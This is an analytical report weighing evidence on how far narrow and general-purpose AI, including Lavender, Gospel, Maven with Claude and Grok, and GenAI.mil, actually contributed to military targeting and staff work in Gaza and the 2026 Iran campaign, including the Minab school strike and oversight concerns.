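It is unclear how thorough the review was in practice. The IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. The officers' accounts deserve extra weight because they admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them, but they are anonymous and spoke to the same journalists. In the RUSI commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the analyst Noah Sylvia writes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Sylvia sees the large number of strikes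 as evidence that people did not thoroughly analyze every target.

Both sides seem to agree that the IDF uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny this, and in November 2023 the military itself said that Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace". If Lavender is just a database, ordinary software did some of what has been credited to AI.

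### Microsoft, OpenAI and a model for spoken Arabic

An Associated Press investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), gives the clearest public evidence that Israel also used general-purpose AI in the war. It draws on internal company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. It found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its prewar level in March 2024. The military bought the OpenAI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

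The 200-fold rise is weak evidence of military value, because the investigation does not give the starting level in absolute terms. Other measures rose much less. The data the military stored with Microsoft doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The military had most likely used very little commercial AI before October 2023.

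An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. The officer also used it to search large amounts of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Azure could find people giving each other directions, and the military could cross-check the results with its own AI systems to locate them.

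This work could influence who became a target, even though the commercial models did not produce Lavender's scores. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can produce text that nobody said. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used, so Whisper may not have contributed to those mistakes. A person who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations, but listening to the original call is an extra step.

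It is also unclear how much of the 200-fold rise involved frontier models, because the investigation's figure includes both language models and narrow tools such as transcription programs.

The timing also makes it unlikely that commercial AI caused the surge in bombing. The IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, but the reported use of commercial AI peaked about five months in, after the heaviest bombing. By April 2024, officers said, the army had stopped mass-producing lists of junior militants to bomb in their homes. Commercial models may also have helped earlier in the war.

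The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also built its own language model, trained on intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages. The Guardian's report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, says the unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* quotes a source who put the training data at 100 billion words, some of it from people not suspected of any crime.

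A source quoted by The Jerusalem Post said the internet doesn't contain enough transcripts of calls and WhatsApp conversations to train such a model. So the unit gathered all the spoken Arabic it had, focusing on the dialects of people it considered hostile. It also taught the model the military terms that armed groups use. The model was still in training in late 2024, so it can't explain the gains of 2023. The investigation did not establish whether the unit had put the model into service.

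The project is evidence that commercial models lacked something the unit needed. Building a much larger model would not give a laboratory recordings of private calls in Gaza, so for this job, access to intercepted speech may matter more than having the most capable general model.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the Guardian reported on August 6 that Unit 8200 was storing a vast number of intercepted Palestinian calls in Azure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees about the decision on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the review, which Microsoft opened after the Guardian's report, had found evidence supporting "elements" of it, although the company had not looked at the customer's data, according to Capacity (2025).

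Microsoft cut off cloud storage and some AI services, but Amnesty International noted that it continued to supply the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). If the unit could change suppliers that easily, the storage gave it useful capacity but not an advantage that depended on Microsoft. The report does not show how easily the unit could replace the AI services.

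### More targets, but how much success?

The IDF hit far more targets in 2023 than in its earlier campaigns in Gaza. +972 collected the totals, which can be used to calculate daily rates.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

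The rate in 2023 was about two to four times as high as in the earlier campaigns, far below the 730-fold increase implied by Kochavi's comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day. Kochavi must have been comparing a wartime rate with quiet years, or counting only some kinds of target, because at 50 a year the army would have needed more than a century to prepare the targets it struck in 2014. The 2021 campaign is a better test of AI's effect, because the new AI-based targeting division was already at work. The army struck fewer targets per day in that campaign than in 2012.

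In the first five days of the war in 2023, the army hit 2,687 targets, or 537 a day, before it gave officers general approval to rely on Lavender's lists. It hit about 410 a day over the next 30 days. Lavender therefore can't explain why the bombing began so fast, though Gospel and targets the army had prepared before the war may have contributed.

The systems more plausibly helped the army maintain that pace. Intelligence sources told +972 that when the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in earlier campaigns, it ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it continued at more than twice that rate. Software that kept producing new targets could remove the shortage that had limited the earlier campaigns.

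New rules also allowed the army to attack more targets. Before the war, it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. After October 7 it extended this to members of Hamas's military wing of any rank, so it needed tens of thousands of names and addresses. It also attacked far more "power targets", such as high-rises, which made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days, compared with nine in the whole 2021 campaign. The army could not have attacked so many homes and high-rises under the old rules, even with the same software, and without the software it would have needed many more analysts to do so under the new rules.

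Once the list was long enough, adding names to it made little difference. One officer said that after each attack on a junior militant, another 36,000 people remained on the list. At 429 targets a day, bombing them all would take almost three months. B., however, recalled commanders shouting for more targets, perhaps at a different time or in a different unit. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. By then the supply of bombs limited the army more than the supply of targets did.

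Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the Israeli military's top information technology officer, credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The officer B. said that Lavender had "proven itself" and that the strikes had hurt Hamas. The military also says that Gospel helps find fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call the system unproven at best.

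The early results don't show a clear military success, or that Hamas's losses rose in proportion to the number of targets struck. In November 2023 the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. That was 3 to 10 percent of Hamas's estimated membership, and at most one militant for every five targets struck. Gaza's authorities had counted about 14,800 deaths, so by the army's estimate 80 to 93 percent of the dead were not militants. The estimate left out some bodies under rubble or in tunnels, and many strikes were meant to destroy weapons or tunnels rather than kill people.

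Two weeks into the war, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military wing did not appear to have suffered significant harm. He thought the most serious blow to its leadership was the killing of Ayman Nofal, who commanded its central Gaza brigade. Nofal was the kind of senior commander whom Israeli intelligence had tracked individually before Lavender. An officer said the army accepted the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill him.

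In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died in a strike. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time, so it did not know whether each strike had killed its target. Lavender's developers therefore lost information they could have used to correct its mistakes. Sylvia warns that a model without such feedback will repeat its errors and may get worse over time.

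The sociologist Yagil Levy, cited by the London Review of Books, argues that by the late 2010s the Israeli army was measuring success by the number of targets it generated and the percentage of assassinations it carried out. An intelligence reservist using the name David told the magazine that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit after October 7. He said that commanders wanted to show success, "so they lowered their standards". In 2024, when the extra targets had still not freed the hostages, David and 41 other reservists refused to serve further in the war and called for all efforts to go into a deal for the hostages' release.

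The investment may even have weakened other parts of Israel's intelligence. Before the war, Michael Milshtein, a former head of the military intelligence department for Palestinian affairs, and the retired general Itzhak Brik warned that the focus on surveillance technology, in both money and attention, was eroding traditional intelligence skills. The October 7 attack surprised Israel even though it had these systems, but that doesn't prove the two men right, since Gospel and Lavender propose targets and do not predict invasions.

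B. thought the bombing had made Israelis safer in the short term but less safe in the long run, because Hamas would find it easier to recruit bereaved families. Sylvia concludes in a commentary that the army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to make it more precise, but does not judge whether the systems helped Israel achieve its war aims.

Conditions in Gaza made the method easier to use. Sylvia notes that the armed groups there had no real air defenses, so aircraft could watch the territory almost constantly, and that Israel had decades of surveillance data on Palestinians. Air supremacy also let Israel act on the target lists at such scale, because aircraft could return to a house whenever the tracking software sent an alert. A list of thousands of home addresses would be much less useful against an enemy that could shoot down the aircraft.

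## Joining data and planning strikes in the US Maven system

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon called its campaign Operation Epic Fury, and its planners used the Maven Smart System, which by then included both narrow detection models and a frontier language model. The Decoder describes the campaign as the US military's first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat. The scoring systems used in Gaza were narrow, so the Iran campaign is the first big air campaign in which a frontier model could plausibly have contributed much to finding and choosing targets.

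### One strike, from sensor to damage report

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how the platform works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. Suppose the target is a missile launcher parked beside a road.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The data include drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and Maven shows them all on one map. Many of these used to arrive on separate systems in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places.

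A computer-vision model finds the launcher in an image and puts a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label, which matters because Maven's detectors have often mistaken tanks for something else. If the analyst nominates the launcher, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The operator compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

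According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), the Army's version then passes the request up the chain of command for approval. The user orders the strike from the same screen, watches the result through drones or satellites, and files the damage assessment in Maven.

Many targets go through a slower process. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places forces may not hit, such as schools. Specialists match the targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Maven can speed up parts of this work, but a building may enter the database years before any detector scans it.

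Finding the launcher is the only step in this example that clearly needs machine learning. Ordinary software could join the feeds, compare fuel and route the request. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If those figures are exact, software that cut collection time to a tenth would make the whole job 7.9 times faster without AI. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, similarly says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

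In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley says commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now see them in minutes with possible targets already marked. Faster delivery and automatic detection both contribute to this gain, and he doesn't separate their effects.

### What the language models add

Claude is available in Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the company's data and tools. Analysts can type a question instead of building a search. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions, receives several courses of action, and moves part of one forward from the same window. It showed what Palantir planned to build, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers had in 2026.

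Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns over time. For example, a vision model might mark launchers at 40 places in a month without connecting them. A language model given the dates, places and labels could find that most of the launchers appeared near the same fuel depot. An analyst would still have to check whether the pattern was real.

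Batir said the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft courses of action. Users can also do tasks closer to office work, such as asking questions about documents they upload, building small tools without writing code, and looking up the rules on which intelligence they may share with an ally. CSIS thinks the last use could make a real difference, because approval to share intelligence is notoriously slow.

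Accounts differ on how closely Claude was involved in choosing targets. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which two people say that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations or missile batteries and get new lists after it reviews damage reports.

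Defense One calls Claude an add-on to Maven, which was joining data and assessing damage before it had any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, Defense One says Claude helps coordinate the other components and does not recommend targets directly.

These accounts may describe the same event from different points of view. If an officer asks for the ten most important radar sites, Claude could search a database, sort the results and write the answer. The officer would see Claude suggest ten targets, although the coordinates came from the database. General models have done badly at locating objects in satellite images, so the precise coordinates probably came from another part of Maven. Claude is more likely to have produced the ranking itself.

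### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history.

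Probasco credits this result to direct access to satellite data, vision software that highlights images for analysts, and digital handling of requests. Claude can't explain it, because Probasco's team did its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Palantir's platform offered some other AI models before then, so another language model may have played a small part.

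The comparison is inexact. Soldiers in the exercises fired at practice targets, and the report doesn't specify whether "performance" means speed, number of targets or accuracy. The 20 people were also only part of the workforce, because at least 21 companies supplied software and updated it in 90-day cycles. Some of the 2,000 staff in 2003 may have done work that engineers or other headquarters did in the exercises. The saving in labor was probably still large, since a hundredfold difference would remain large even after substantial corrections to the counts.

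Chad Wahlquist, a Palantir architect, used the same numbers at a company conference on March 12, 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that about 20 operators now manage what once required roughly 2,000 intelligence officers. The war in Iran was then less than two weeks old, so a listener could easily have mistaken an old exercise result for a new combat result.

A smaller staff also has less time to think about each target. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours if 2,000 people shared the work. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm an obvious tank in a desert, but it isn't enough to investigate who uses a building.

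### Tenfold, then fivefold

CSIS also cites an estimate in Manson's book from an unnamed NGA official, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 100 targets a day before computer vision.

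The table shows how much each kind of AI appears to add when it arrives first or second. The second row is hypothetical and assumes that language models would have brought the same fivefold gain without vision software.

| What arrives first | Targets a day with it alone | Targets a day with both | Added by vision | Added by language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 4,000 |
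| Language models | 500 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 400 |

Supporters of narrow AI and of frontier models can both correctly cite the same data. A supporter of narrow AI can point out that computer vision multiplied the number of daily targets by ten, while language models multiplied it by five. Language models also depend on the detections from computer vision, and without those detections they might have added far fewer than 400 targets a day. A supporter of frontier models can reply that 4,000 of the 4,900 extra targets, or 82 percent, came only after language models were introduced.

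One way to settle such disputes is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each component's contribution over both orders in which the two could be added. By this measure, vision accounts for 2,700 extra targets a day and language models for 2,200, or 55 and 45 percent. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show what the Pentagon would lose without one of them, which is the more practical question. If the fivefold figure is right, removing the language models would cut Maven's capacity by 80 percent, and removing vision would cut it by 90 percent.

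There are good reasons to doubt the figures. The NGA was responsible for Maven's computer-vision models, while another Pentagon office managed the text functions, so an NGA official had some reason to rate vision highly. That makes the same official's praise for language models a little more believable. The figures from GZERO Media don't independently confirm the estimate, because they also come from Manson and may have the same source. The official didn't explain how anyone had measured either gain. Part of the tenfold gain may also have come from the software that joined the data, which arrived over the same years as the vision models.

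The figures also count only targets processed, and a system that doubled the number of bad suggestions would process more of them.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The Iran campaign gives some idea of how much of this capacity the US military needed. The totals below come from CSIS, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the White House accounting that Klare cites.

| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
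|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 12 days, to March 11 | 5,500 | 458 |
| Days 13 to 38 | About 7,500 | 288 |
| All 38 days | More than 13,000 | 342 |

If Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day without language models, its older components could have handled almost three times the campaign's daily average. The first day's total nearly reached 1,000, but planners had prepared many of those targets before the war. This is evidence against the idea that Claude made the scale of the campaign possible.

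It isn't conclusive, because staffs examine more targets than they strike. They reject some, postpone others, and recheck sites after an attack to see whether they need another. If only one in 15 processed targets led to a strike, the campaign would have needed to process the full 5,000 a day. The Pentagon has not published the actual ratio.

Israel averaged 429 targets a day in the first 35 days in Gaza, more than the US averaged in Iran, and Israel's known targeting systems didn't need a language model. The military task was easier in Gaza, but an air force can find and bomb several hundred targets a day without a frontier model if it accepts lower-quality targets.

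CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it used for comparison. The total would also depend on the number of aircraft, missiles and crews, not just the software. Manson told Tech Policy Press that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI", although she had separately established that US forces were using Maven with both computer vision and Claude.

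The clearest time saving in the campaign came from a different tool. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, testified that a small team built software that converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The tool does in two to three seconds what took people 20 to 30 minutes.

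The time saved matters because a warning can arrive too late to help a crew. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but gave no number. By then, Iranian fire had brought down two US aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Conley spoke only of AI "bots", which could be language models, simpler programs or both, so the gain can't be credited to either general-purpose models or narrow AI.

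### Sixty million tokens for each target

Pentagon officials often cite how heavily soldiers use Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use on classified networks rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign and daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens. That peak was 4,425 percent above the earlier level, which implies earlier daily use of roughly 440 million tokens.

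Dividing 20 billion tokens by the campaign's average of 342 targets a day gives about 58 million tokens per target. Stanley equates two billion tokens with up to 6 million pages, so this would be up to about 175,000 pages per target. Even if the peak came on the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, there would be up to 60,000 pages for each, which is more than any staff needs to decide whether to bomb a radar station.

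Most of the tokens must have gone to other work, or to models reading the same material many times. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may reread its instructions and documents at every step. For example, one analyst might ask a good question and find a launcher using 50,000 tokens, while another might use 50 million, a thousand times as many, running agents over old reports all night and find nothing.

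The peak also seems less remarkable given the number of users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The peak was therefore somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens per user. Breaking Defense notes that one civilian power user, such as a programmer, can use up to 250,000 tokens in a day.

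In June, after the 38-day campaign, Maven users were still processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network alone. Soldiers evidently find the language models useful, and the uses may well be valuable. But the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the Iran conflict, and token counts don't show what the models contributed.

### Claude or Grok?

Public accounts differ on which frontier model to credit. In March 2026 the Washington Post attributed the first day's pace to Maven with Claude embedded in it. Its account, which appears in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the system. Two of them said that most parts of the military were using Claude with Maven every day.

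Named officials support the claim that Claude was in use. Senator Mark Kelly told a hearing that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had described Claude's use in operations against Iran as "active right now", according to a transcript on Capitol Releases. The Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and begun to remove its model. This testimony deserves extra weight because admitting continued reliance on a banned supplier reflected badly on the department.

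On June 15, Stanley credited a different model, Grok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes his sworn declaration that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency that a government version of Grok had made possible.

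He made the statement in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had brought against xAI for running 27 gas turbines in Mississippi without air pollution permits. The turbines power the data centers behind Grok. The Justice Department wanted the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would harm national security. That argument is stronger if Grok has already proved useful in war. Stanley did not explain how military operators had used Grok, according to C4ISRNet (2026), and Common Dreams notes that he identified none of the 2,000 targets.

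The timing is also hard to explain. C4ISRNet places the 2,000 strikes in the first four days of the war. Nine days before the war began, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems and that Grok was available only on unclassified ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that adding a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Even after SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply classified networks, CSIS could not establish which of their models would reach Maven.

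Stanley may still have been telling the truth. Maven also runs on unclassified networks, where Grok could have helped with logistics or public sources, and the Pentagon may have connected Grok to secret networks sooner than anyone announced. The passages that the Justice Department quotes don't place the 96 hours at the start of the war. Stanley also had a reason to be careful that the Post's unnamed sources didn't have, because a false sworn statement can lead to prosecution. But "enabled" is a loose word that can describe even a minor tool's role in an operation.

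The evidence that planners used Claude is therefore better than the evidence that they used Grok for the opening strikes. Neither account compares the results with those of Maven alone, so neither shows how many strikes the model added. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the 13,000 targets can be credited only to the whole platform and the forces that carried out the attacks.

Even less is known about Claude's reported role in Venezuela, where US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13 that the military had used Claude through a Palantir platform. Forecast International's *Anthropic and the U.S. DoD* (2026) calls that report "exceptionally light on details" and notes that the military may have used other models too.

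*The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says Claude reportedly helped plan and execute the raid, which could mean anything from summarizing reports to comparing routes into Caracas. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI, a question it described as routine. Outsiders can't credit Claude with the result when its own developer had to ask whether it was used.

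### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next to it, but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and US planners treated the school as a military target.

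Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed "human error in wartime". But according to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though Klare still considers AI's role unclear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school.

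Software almost certainly did not create the original error. The outdated record was about ten years old, and a staff working with paper maps could have copied it too. Defense One argues that Maven still made the disaster more likely, because the targeting process moved faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but the staff's failure to catch the error doesn't show that speed was the reason. The strike came on the first day, so planners probably had more time to examine this target than targets found later in the war.

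Speed can raise the number of mistakes even if it doesn't change the error rate. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in a target database are out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets a day for 38 days would hit 38 wrong sites, while one that strikes 13,000 targets in the same period would hit 130. To hit no more wrong sites than the slower force, the faster one would need better records or checks that cut its error rate to less than a third of that level.

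Both kinds of AI could help with those checks. Vision software could compare old and new satellite images and flag a fence or a playground, and a language model could search public sources for a school at the same address. Each check would need only a small share of the computing power that Maven used on its busiest day. But people may trust the list more because software produced it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, fears that human approval could become "a mere formality".

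Stanley answers that people and machines both make mistakes and should check each other. He says that a human always analyzes the situation and applies context and legal intent, and that his office tests its algorithms diligently. This is less reassuring because, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon had halved the staff of the office that oversees much of this testing and closed most of its programs to protect civilians.

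### Faster targeting and the aims of the war

Joshi's objection would apply even if every target had been correct. Defense One reports that he sees "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. Planners could show that they had destroyed many targets without explaining how this would make Iran's leaders do what Washington wanted.

The White House list partly answers Joshi's criticism. It includes more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial ones. An opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes removing Iran's conventional military capabilities as part of the mission. If that was the main aim, destroying an air defense battery contributes directly to it. The criticism is stronger if the aim was to change the Iranian government's decisions, because a count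 of destroyed batteries doesn't measure that.

Klare writes that military officials also see rapid targeting as a way to disable Iranian forces and keep them from recovering. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". It is reasonable to think that speed could help win battles this way. To test the idea, the Pentagon would have to show how quickly Iran rebuilt what it lost and how much Iran would have benefited from slower targeting.

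By September Stanley was worried about supply. At the conference that Harper covered, he praised the 13,000 strikes but asked whether the supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years. He said the military was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting data on logistics and procurement. The war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of its munitions. Striking the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly handle would use up 13,000 munitions in less than three days, at one munition per target.

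## Intelligence reading, staff work and operational planning

General-purpose models should be at their best in headquarters work, much of which consists of reading messages, drafting documents and comparing plans. An officer writing a report can wait three seconds for an answer, which would be too slow for a drone chasing a truck. General-purpose models also face less competition from narrow systems here, because a vehicle detector can't summarize a stack of reports.

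### From an intercepted call to a report

Suppose an army records a call in which a soldier asks for "forty cucumbers at the school by six", where "cucumbers" is slang for shells. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and translation software puts the text into the analyst's language. Another program picks out the place, the time and the item, and links the call to earlier ones by the same speaker. A language model can then summarize the day's calls or answer questions about them. But a literal translation would miss that the soldier was asking for ammunition. Israel's Unit 8200 trained its own model on intercepted Arabic with this kind of problem in mind.

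Small models trained for one job can transcribe and sort the material. A general-purpose model is most useful afterwards, when an analyst asks a question nobody planned for, such as which units complained about fuel this week.

Errors accumulate from step to step. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, about 81 percent of messages come through all four correctly. An early mistake is also hard to spot later, because a summary of a bad transcript can read as smoothly as a summary of a good one.

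Griselda is a text-analysis tool that feeds chats and intercepted Russian communications into Delta. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, as saying that Griselda processes thousands of messages from sources such as satellites, drones, social media and breached enemy databases. He also said that users can retrieve information 28 seconds after it appears in the system. Griselda also feeds Kropyva, so a report can reach a gun crew quickly.

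The 28-second figure measures how quickly reports are delivered, not whether they are accurate. Fedorov was also promoting Brave1, which supported the developers, and inviting others to apply. He called Griselda a system based on artificial intelligence, which could mean a large language model or a set of small text classifiers, so its gains can't be credited to frontier models.

### What does 99 percent measure?

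The boldest claim about this work, from the summary of CSIS's study of Ukraine, is that AI replaces 99 percent of human labor in analyzing sound and text for intelligence. The summary doesn't define the measure, which could be hours, staff, or the share of messages that no person reads.

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence unit collects 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are useful. At one minute per message, analysts would need 167 hours to read them all. Software reads them instead and passes on 100, including 40 of the 50 useful ones. The analysts can read those in 1.7 hours, which cuts their reading time by 99 percent.

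If analysts also spend half an hour checking each promising message against other sources, the old method takes 192 hours and the new one takes 52, so the saving falls to 73 percent. The software has also missed ten useful messages, and analysts will not notice because they do not read the messages it rejects.

The baseline is also doubtful. A unit without software would hardly have spent 167 hours a day reading messages, so it would have left most of them unread. In that case the software replaces little work that anyone was doing, but it lets the unit search far more material. That may be worth more than the saved hours, but it needs a different measure, such as how many useful messages reached a commander in time.

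Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims a similar saving for images. According to its *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*, AI saves analysts "up to 90%" of the time they spend searching for targets in pictures and video. Narrow detectors do that searching. The two percentages are too vague to show which saving is larger, but they suggest that language models are not the only AI that can save most of the search time.

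US officials are more cautious about reading and analysis. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence. Damchik said at a software company's event in November that AI helps people research and query data faster, but that vendors and others have repeatedly overpromised automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today".

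Damchik did say that AI had proved useful in one job, automated target recognition. He credited this partly to large language models, although the detectors known to do that job in Maven and Delta are vision models. Even a specialist adviser can confuse the two when talking about "AI", so an official who praises language models may be describing another kind of system.

### A chatbot for three million people

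The Pentagon's largest experiment with frontier models is GenAI.mil, an office tool launched in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models on an unclassified network. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two arrived at the end of August 2026.

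| Reported | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, before GenAI.mil | About 80,000 people using generative AI | James Mazol, Pentagon research official |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million users | Hale |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million users | Kelley |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million of 3 million personnel have used it | Mazol |
| September 24, 2026 | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

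The June figure comes from *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), and the July figure from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports both of Mazol's numbers.

The last two rows conflict. Mazol gives 1.7 million as the number of people who have ever used the platform, but *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number for a single week. Mazol may have used an old total, or the higher figure may count some people more than once. Either way, more than half of the department has probably tried the tool.

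The Pentagon mandated the use of GenAI.mil, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), so trying it wasn't entirely voluntary. Mazol's estimate of half a million "power users", who seem to use generative AI nearly every day, is better evidence that people find it helpful. They make up about 29 percent of users and 17 percent of all personnel. But some of them may also have managers who require it. One official told DefenseScoop that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once.

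Most of the known uses are ordinary office work. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that one example was filling out travel forms. Hale reports that officials use the platform to produce reports to Congress. At the event Mitchell covered, Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI had been a "critical force enabler" in personnel and logistics management, but he gave no figures.

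This work has military value, because an army that fills out forms faster can spend more time training, and a logistics officer who finds the right spare part helps an aircraft fly. But the platform's published figures show only how many people use it, and don't measure hours saved or any effect on a battle.

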